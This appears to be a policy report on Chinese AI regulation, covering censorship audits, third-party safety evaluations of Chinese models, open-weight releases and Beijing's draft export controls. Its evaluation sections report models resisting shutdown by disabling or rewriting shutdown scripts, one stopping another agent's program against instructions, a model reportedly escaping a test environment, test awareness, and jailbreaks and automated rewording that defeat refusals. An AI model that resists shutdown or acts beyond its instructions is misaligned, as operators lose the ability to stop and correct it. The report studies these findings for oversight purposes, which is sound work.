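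Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, can weaken censorship. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in less than 0.5 percent of answers from six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. However, *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports that such models skipped their reasoning, without explicitly refusing, in more than 44 percent of outputs on sensitive prompts. The prompt format may explain the conflict, because DeepSeek recommends one that forces the models to reason. Training on a foreign model's answers might similarly make a Chinese lab's model somewhat less censored, but none of these audits tested that.

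The most direct evidence that regulation changes the models comes from the regulators. According to an official account of the 2025 campaign against AI misuse, which Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies made their systems block politically sensitive content more accurately. Officials also make companies retrain models that fail the pre-launch tests. Given this evidence and the audits, regulation is very likely a main cause of the refusals. How much it contributes to the slanted answers is less certain, because training on state media could produce many of them without any order from the CAC.

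### What the censorship costs

Ciel Qi predicted in *AI in Chains* (2023) that content controls would narrow Chinese models' training data and could impair their performance. ChinaTalk's later article *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

In a small experiment, Naseh and colleagues directly measured how many censored examples it takes to make a model censor a topic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. With 30, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

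| Test | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| General mathematics (MATH 500) | 84.6% | 81.2% |

Two scores rose slightly and one fell. All six versions with censored examples did a little worse on general mathematics than the version without any, so the examples may slightly reduce performance, but far less than Qi feared. However, the censorship spread to other political topics, and the model sometimes answered science questions without reasoning first.

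The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. The resulting model, R1-1776, censored none of its answers to Naseh and colleagues' prompts and scored about the same as R1 on reasoning tests. The lack of improvement also suggests that censorship had not been holding back R1's reasoning.

Censorship seems to harm the models' reliability more than their capability. Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The American security company CrowdStrike found a more serious problem in the code that DeepSeek's R1 writes. It set 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in wording, and ran each combination five times, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Some variations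 mentioned a politically sensitive group or place that was irrelevant to the task.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that political triggers made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 percent more likely, in relative terms, to produce severely insecure code. According to Lawfare, 19 percent of R1's ordinary answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16 percent for a Western open model. R1's share rose to 27 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The insecure code is more likely a side effect of political training than something DeepSeek intended, but the test can't establish which.

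These experiments cover fine-tuning, so they don't show how much filtering the training data hurts a model's performance. Measuring that would require training the same frontier model twice, once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data. No published study has done this.

### How strong the restrictions are

Adding a political restriction takes little training. In another of Naseh and colleagues' experiments, ten examples with the same stock refusal were enough to make a model censor 98.5 percent of questions about Taiwan. A lab preparing for the security assessment has much more to do, because it must cover all 31 risks without making the model refuse permitted questions. Even so, the technical work looks easy for a company that can train a frontier model. Chinese labs would have little reason to do this work if they faced no restraint, and some have clearly built the restrictions into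 their models' weights as well as their apps.

The restrictions are also weak against determined users. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword refused requests, making up to 64 attempts at each. In preliminary results, the search got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5 percent of the English requests they had first refused. Claude and Gemini complied with a much smaller share, although they were not the strictest models initially.

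This may be good enough for political censorship, because most people won't try 64 versions of a question about a protest. But a safeguard against biological weapons also has to stop the few people who would try that many times.

Training a model to avoid political topics like Tiananmen probably does not also teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as those involving violence or cyberattacks. Frank compared the internal signal for political sensitivity with the one for refusing harmful requests. In four of five small models, three of them Chinese, the two signals were almost unrelated. The results for the fifth, GLM-4, depended on which political prompts Frank used.

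## Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards in Chinese models

If China's rules reduced catastrophic risk, the effect should be visible in how Chinese models behave. A chatbot would refuse to help someone grow a pathogen or break into a company's network, and would keep refusing when the user reworded the request or hid its purpose. An AI agent would let its operators shut it down.

A model is dangerous to the extent that it can do harmful things and its safeguards fail to stop it. Evaluators therefore separately measure what a model can do without safeguards and how well its refusals and filters work. A weak model can be fairly harmless even without safeguards, but that would not be an effect of Chinese regulation. None of the rules limits how capable a model may become, so any effect they have should appear in the safeguards.

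Chinese labs publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Nine of those models had results published by launch. The companies may have run more tests privately, but most of the public evidence comes from outsiders.

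### DeepSeek from 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early baseline, the *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. CAISI is part of NIST, the US national standards institute, and tests AI models for the government. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

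The most thorough later test is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers a model DeepSeek released in August 2026. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise the findings. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack.

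Concordia found V4 Pro less capable of harm than the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Le Monde Informatique adds that these results do not show that V4 Pro could help with every stage of developing a biological weapon.

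V4 Pro was substantially safer than the version DeepSeek had released in April, but its safety scores still fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia used jailbreaks that adapt to the model's answers. Guardrails, the extra filters around a hosted model, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

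DeepSeek built R1's political restrictions into the weights, whereas V4 Pro's protection against misuse depends much more on guardrail software around the model. This difference may reflect what Chinese officials test. It may also arise because dangerous requests are harder to recognise than questions about Tiananmen.

### Hacking ability and willingness to help

Western governments have tested Chinese models most closely for cyberattack risks. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. CAISI had tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 earlier that month.

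Both evaluations used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The table gives percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), except for Kimi K3, whose score comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

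| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Moving software to another language (PortBench) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57 | 66 | 80 | 93 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41 | 71 | 78 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38 | 48 | 61 | 91 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 32 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21 | 39 | 42 | 91 |
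| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Not given | 32 | 44 | 90 |

GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint evaluation, so gaps of a few points between the two sources mean little. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them.

The Chinese models are clearly behind at hacking, but this can be explained without crediting CAC regulation or the labs' own caution. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are just as far behind at translating harmless programs from one programming language to another, while they nearly match the American models on science questions. A weakness in long programming tasks would explain both gaps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation from stronger models as another cause for Kimi.

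In a harder test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

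Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. For GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated malicious purpose.

The second result shows that GLM-5.2's response depends more on how a request sounds than on what the work involves, so a criminal could get help by leaving out the motive. This doesn't necessarily show negligence, because security researchers routinely build exploits for known vulnerabilities, and a model that always refused would be useless to them.

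GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI compared the safeguards of Chinese and American models under unequal conditions. It downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them without extra filters, as someone hosting a model privately would. It tested the American models with all the filters that ordinary customers meet. This was a fair test of what each model offers a malicious user, but it is much weaker evidence about the chatbot that Z.ai runs in China, which is the product the CAC regulates.

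These tests understate the danger even for downloaded models. CAISI used only prompts to try to get past GLM-5.2's refusals, while someone with the weights can alter the model to remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Some safeguards seem to be improving. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2, and the model withstood automated attacks longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed ones. Neither government evaluation covers later changes. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence, and by then Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

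### Shutdown and loss of control

Chinese evaluators have done more than the two Western institutes to test Chinese models publicly for loss of control. Beijing-based Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

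The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another task, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. The Fangcun researchers thought the model could prioritize finishing a task over acting cautiously.

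Concordia AI found very similar behavior in V4 Pro, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. It also found V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods. The model sometimes resists shutdown in a test, but it probably could not keep resisting operators determined to stop it.

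These percentages are uncertain because both evaluators noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle and do something it would not do to a real operator.

Congressman Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter to the Commerce Department that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment. Last Week in AI reports that models from three American labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also reached the live internet during evaluations that summer.

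Officials in Beijing know that their present tests do not cover this. In an October article carried by Xinhua, Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, wrote that the risk was spreading from harmful content to agents that exceed their authority. CAICT had reproduced such behaviour in its own tests, where some frontier models attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu said that China needed better ways to test for dangerous autonomous abilities, and to test both models still in development and those already in use. The article proposes independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, and new tests after major updates.

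### Concordia's risk index

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform uses the same benchmarks to follow many Chinese and Western models over several years. It tracked 15 leading developers worldwide in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform*, a summary of its first report in 2025.

Concordia builds its Risk Index from two scores. The Capability Score reflects results on benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill, such as hacking challenges and questions relevant to chemical weapons. The Safety Score reflects whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly, with dishonesty treated as an early sign of loss of control. A model that is very capable and poorly protected has the highest risk. The index can therefore rise even if a lab's safeguards don't change,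 because a model that refuses as often as its predecessor but hacks much better is more dangerous when the refusals fail.

In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index on record rose 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biology, 17 percent in chemistry and 50 percent in loss of control. Safeguards were often poor. On one benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 against 31 jailbreaks.

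Those results favour two American labs, but the other trends do not divide by country. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. During the same period, biology risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models. Among American models, loss-of-control risk rose sharply in xAI's Grok.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent all operated under the Interim Measures throughout that year, so the Measures alone can't explain why some became safer and one became riskier. Officials may have put more pressure on some labs than on others, but the CAC has published nothing to suggest that it did so over biology. It seems more likely that the labs had different priorities.

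In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The Chinese rules could have contributed to the improvement, since they require providers to act against users who break the law. But the platform also covers Western labs, which were working on misuse without any order from Beijing. Labs may also have found it easier to train a model to refuse a question than to keep an agent within its instructions for hours, which would explain the stagnation.

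On 12 August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Such a threshold is a warning level that marks models whose dangerous capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. It has no legal force, and no Chinese rule requires a lab to pause or add safeguards when its model crosses one.

New tests or new scoring may account for part of the August jump, since Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. A severalfold rise in the index also doesn't mean that an attack has become several times as likely. Still, the direction of the change agrees with the cyber evaluations, in which an open-weight Chinese model completed a network attack that only closed models had managed before.

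### Who runs the tests

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in American AI companies' success. A finding that Chinese models are weaker and less safe serves that interest. Politics also affects what the department publishes. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

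Concordia has the opposite conflict of interest, because it is a Chinese organisation that works with Chinese labs, and DeepSeek paid for its largest public evaluation. This makes its unflattering results more believable, since neither Concordia nor DeepSeek gained much from reporting that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts. CAISI and Concordia both found DeepSeek's models behind the frontier in dangerous capabilities and easy to jailbreak. National bias is a poor explanation for these shared findings because the two evaluators have opposed interests.

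### Politics and hazards in the same model

As with the censorship audits, comparing Chinese models with American ones cannot isolate the effect of regulation, because the labs also differ in computing power, talent and spending on safety. Any of these differences might make a Chinese model easier to jailbreak than Claude.

Comparing how a single model responds to different kinds of harmful or prohibited requests holds the company, training period, staff and budget constant. If the model firmly refuses political requests but helps with a cyberattack, a lack of money or skill is a poor explanation, because the lab could evidently train refusals when it wanted to. The contrast is better evidence of what the lab thought it had to prevent.

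The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered both subjects. Besides failing to refuse malicious requests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. Khanna complains that CAISI has since stopped publishing its results on how Chinese models manipulate their output. Comparing newer models therefore requires combining separate studies. The political results below for the three newer models come from Quelle and colleagues' test of social media posts in English.

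| Model | Political content | Hazardous requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading official narratives as American ones | Responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kept 41% of China-critical claims at full strength or stronger | August version lost 40 to 65 points of safety under adaptive jailbreaks |
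| Kimi K3 | Kept 24% of China-critical claims at full strength or stronger | Attempted exploits and a network attack |
| GLM-5.2 | Kept 92% of China-critical claims at full strength or stronger | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit tasks |

Kimi K3 fits the idea that China enforces its AI rules mainly on political content. It weakened or declined to make most claims critical of China, yet it tried to break into a network. GLM-5.2 fits much less well, since it wrote freely about Chinese politics in English and still refused most openly malicious cyber requests. Its developer, Z.ai, faces the same rules as Kimi's developer, Moonshot, so the refusals of hacking requests by Z.ai's models probably result more from the company's own choices than from the CAC.

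The rows also mix different kinds of test. Quelle and colleagues asked openly for political posts, while the exploit tasks looked like ordinary security work. Open requests for help with a crime are a fairer comparison to the political requests, and GLM-5.2 did well on those. CAISI's jailbreak results for R1-0528 have no political result to compare with, because CAISI did not report how well the model's censorship held up under the same attack.

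Liu and colleagues overcame most political refusals by repeatedly rewording the requests, so political refusals may be as fragile as refusals of hazardous requests. If so, weak protection against jailbreaks reflects how well the labs train their models to refuse more than what Beijing wants refused.

Liu and colleagues also came closest to a proper comparison by giving the same models both political requests and other harmful requests. But they tested too few models to establish a difference, and their test does not establish how the models would respond to requests for help with mass-casualty weapons.

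A lab might restrict political topics more tightly than exploit development even if it cared equally about both, because it would lose less revenue and the topics are easier to list. Few customers pay for a chatbot that will discuss Tiananmen, but a lab whose model refuses all exploit development loses security companies and programmers as customers.

Every leading Chinese lab runs a public chatbot in China and is therefore subject to the rules, so nobody can observe what Moonshot or DeepSeek would build without CAC regulation. Their models would probably refuse fewer political requests without it. These tests provide no evidence that the models would also refuse fewer requests about weapons or hacking, but can't rule it out.

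If TC260 added questions about pathogens and malware to the security assessment, researchers could compare each lab's models from before and after the change. If the later models refused many more hazardous requests but about the same share of political ones, that would be good evidence that the CAC can make frontier labs reduce a catastrophic risk.

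## Release of model weights and the draft export controls

The CAC can make a company retrain a chatbot, restrict its users or take it offline, but only because the company runs it. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, often in countries where the CAC has no authority. Chinese labs publish weights on a large scale. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that in 2025 downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time, and that Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

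### What the filing regime misses

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Publishing model weights on Hugging Face is not obviously such a service, and a Brazilian company that downloads Kimi K3 to build a chatbot for Brazilians is clearly not offering one, so it has nothing to file. Moonshot has to file its own Kimi chatbot in China, but that approval covers a service with filters, blocked keywords and identity checks, none of which come with the download. The Measures also don't require a lab to complete the filing before it publishes the weights.

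Inside China, the rules apply again as soon as a company offers a downloaded model to the public. The company becomes the provider, so it must file the service and is responsible for what the model writes. The national standard no longer requires the underlying model to have been filed as well.

Responsibility becomes much less clear after someone modifies the weights. If a stranger trains the refusals out of a model and uses it to write malware, Article 9 of the Interim Measures holds the provider of the service responsible for its content, but the lab that published the weights isn't the provider. Article 14 requires providers to correct a model that produces illegal content, but a lab can't correct copies it has given away. The deep synthesis provisions also put duties on "technical supporters", a term that fits a lab with a contract and a customer better than one that has never heard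 of the user. In civil cases, the Supreme People's Court's guidance makes software providers liable only if they were at fault, as Yablonskaya explains. A judge might think it careless to publish weights without checking how easily someone could remove the safeguards, but no published case seems to have addressed this question.

Chinese specialists know about the gap. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised it in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Nobody can take back published weights, and once people have modified them and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them.

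A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use the models at a scale that would threaten China, and because the United States already has better ones. This argument concerns China's own security and is less reassuring about a criminal group, which needs only one working copy and can rent the hardware. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. That cost would stop most individuals, but not a company that sells access to the model and does little to vet its customers.

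Beijing also gains a good deal from open weights. Developers around the world improve an open model at no cost to its maker, which helps when computing power is scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Banks, ministries and the army can run open models offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that might cut them off. Cheung and Wang conclude that openness suits Beijing's idea of security, which includes technological independence and economic development.

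### From private talks to Announcement No. 48

Most of the 2026 proposals for controlling model weights were tiered. At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested requiring a simple filing for basic open-source technology, and a security assessment and export controls for frontier technology. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed.

Huang Li, another legal scholar, proposed a list of models that labs may not publish. It covers any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The list matches the hazards that worry Western safety researchers more closely than any rule the CAC enforces. Read literally, its clause on vulnerabilities would probably have blocked the release of Kimi K3, which can exploit software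 flaws.

Meanwhile, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says that Chinese officials began closed-door meetings with the labs in June, led by the commerce ministry and also involving the state planning agency. That month the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. RANE's summary of that report says the limits might cover open weights as well as closed models. Officials also raised the idea of making the theft or leak of model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

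OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a more specific option, citing two people involved. Foreigners could keep using Chinese AI services but would face limits on downloading the weights. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and officials had decided nothing at that point. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

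On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which contains a proposal and an order that news reports often conflate (商务部, 2026). The ministries propose adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. The order took effect on publication and requires companies to register a deal with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the labs must register these exports but are not yet subject to the proposed bans and licence requirements.

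### What the draft would control

The table lists the main AI entries, with thresholds from *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang. "Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's data security law, and core data is the more sensitive.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code that AI generates and mutates | Ban | Not given |
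| Large models trained on China's core data | Ban | The data used |
| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban | High performance |
| Large models trained on China's important data | Licence | The data used |
| Core technology of large models | Licence | 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| Planning by agents | Licence | Splits a task into 20 or more steps, with 80% accuracy and 90% success on each step |
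| Teams of agents | Licence | 60 or more working at once, with limits on delay and inconsistency |
| Use of tools by agents | Licence | 200 or more outside tools, chosen with 90% accuracy |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Licence | Not given |
| Computing clusters | Licence | 10,000 or more accelerator chips |

Whether a lab needs a licence also depends on how the model leaves the country. *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, defines the test as whether restricted technology moves out of China. A customer in Jakarta who sends questions to a model in Hangzhou receives only answers, so access through an API, an app or a website falls outside the controls on model technology. Lightweight versions that run on a phone or laptop also fall outside them.

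| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft, if the model is restricted |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence or similar relief |
| Installation on the lab's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar relief possible |
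| Other installation on servers abroad | Licence |

The exemption for APIs protects most of the labs' foreign revenue. It also leaves one route to misuse open, since a hacker can get help from a hosted model as well as from a downloaded one, but the lab can monitor a hosted model and cut the hacker off.

### The three tests for a restricted model

A model needs to meet only one of the three tests. The compute test is the hardest to check from outside, because labs seldom publish the figure, but a common rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

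training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Only active parameters count, because many large models use only a few of their specialised parts for any one token.

Take a hypothetical model with 60 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

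6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25

The main run's compute is about a seventh of the 10^26 threshold. The lab could double the total with further training and still be well below the threshold. To reach it on the main run alone, the lab would need either about 280 trillion tokens or about 420 billion active parameters. Chinese labs are short of chips, so this test will probably apply to few of their models for now.

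The size test counts all the parameters, active or not. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and meets it whatever its training compute was. Nanfengchuang applied the draft to four existing models:

| Model | Parameters | Test met | Weights public? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Published version outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Open version only | Open version outside the controls |
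| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Licence to install it abroad |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes | Published version outside the controls |

A lab could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid, because labs want their models to rank high, but it is also the vaguest. Nanfengchuang doesn't say whose ranking would count, and a model's position can change in a week.

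None of the three tests measures danger. A small model trained on virology data could be far more useful to a terrorist than Kimi K3 and meet none of them. A model that can write working attacks would stop meeting the ranking test once ten better models came out, though it would be just as dangerous. The separate entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery do address a hazard, but it is unclear whether they apply only to specialised tools or to any general model that is good at hacking. The broader reading would cover most frontier models.

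### Does a first release of weights count as already public?

Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion does not seem to cover the first release of a new model's weights, because the model is private until the upload, and the upload is the act that sends it abroad. If publishing a model were enough to exempt it, the draft could never apply to open weights, and the ministry would have had no reason to offer automatic licences for open-sourcing.

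The ministry says in its answers that the controls do not cover technology that is already public, and that open-sourcing a listed AI technology qualifies for an automatic licence or similar relief, which in most cases lets a lab export as soon as it reports. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reads the draft the same way. This reading seems clearly the better one. Under it, the version of Kimi K3 that anyone can already download is exempt, but Moonshot would have to apply before publishing a successor that met one of the tests.

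The exclusion probably covers only what a lab has published. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that few developers of open-weight models also share their training data and code. Moonshot might well need a licence to sell Kimi K3's unpublished training methods to a foreign company, even though the weights are free.

An automatic licence places little burden on a lab, and the ministry mentions no safety test in its answers as a condition for getting one. A lab would not have to show that its model refuses to help with a pathogen, or that it still refuses after a few hours of retraining. The main change is that officials would know about a release beforehand. If they later wanted to hold one back, they could require an ordinary licence instead, probably without a new law.

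### The registration duty

Exporters must register three kinds of deal: transfers of ownership to someone abroad, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and changes that put a foreign party in control of the technology. The ministry can add others by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and then report who is receiving it, where, for what purpose and at what price.

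The announcement doesn't mention open weights among the deals to register, but a release seems to fit the second kind because an open licence lets anyone abroad use the technology. Officials apparently agree. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The form is an odd fit for a free download, which has no price and no single recipient.

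Registration is a light burden. The announcement gives no grounds for refusing a registration and names no penalty for failing to register, though the foreign trade law behind the announcement may provide one. The announcement hasn't stopped new releases either. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public within days.

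### Technology, leverage or safety

Officials give safety as a main reason for the AI entries. The commerce ministry said that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-generated malware against critical infrastructure, and Xinhua reports that the ministry aims to keep AI under human control. Some entries support this explanation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that, besides malicious code, the draft would ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens and for enhancing them by growing them through many generations. However, an export ban doesn't restrict the use of these techniques inside China, and a lab could develop a dangerous model there without asking the commerce ministry.

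Protecting Chinese technology better explains the large-model entries. Their tests cover the biggest and best models, and the entries appear beside advanced chip designs and solar cells. The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That would make sense for protecting a commercial lead, but makes little sense for guarding against malware, which can still do harm when it is old. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says that updating the catalogue stops cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked".

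The case of Manus probably influenced the drafters. The start-up had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and then agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The registration duty covers such deals because it applies when a foreign party takes control of Chinese technology.

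The timing also suggests that the draft is meant as leverage over Washington. It came a few weeks after the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), thought the draft exposed how fragile the truce was and warned that the United States might retaliate. Nanfengchuang calls the control list a bargaining chip in talks on AI governance. The ministry denies targeting any country, but it would say this whether or not it was true. A draft whose terms are still open is useful in a negotiation, but officials had been consulting the labs since June, so the autumn talks can't be the only reason for the draft.

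The draft's lenient treatment of open weights fits none of these explanations well. A government determined to protect its best models, put pressure on American users or keep hacking tools from criminals would be unlikely to promise automatic licences for releasing those models openly. Most likely, officials value open release for other reasons and wrote the controls to accommodate it. They also seem to have backed away from the limits on foreign downloads that they reportedly discussed in the summer.

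### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

Those who expect a crackdown think more capable models will force one. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, Beijing may decide, as the US has, that they are too dangerous to release, especially openly. Uren also expects restrictions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open-weight release of a model as capable as Kimi K3.

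Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing isn't shutting off the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. Gradient Flow doesn't expect Chinese open models to disappear soon but no longer takes every future release for granted.

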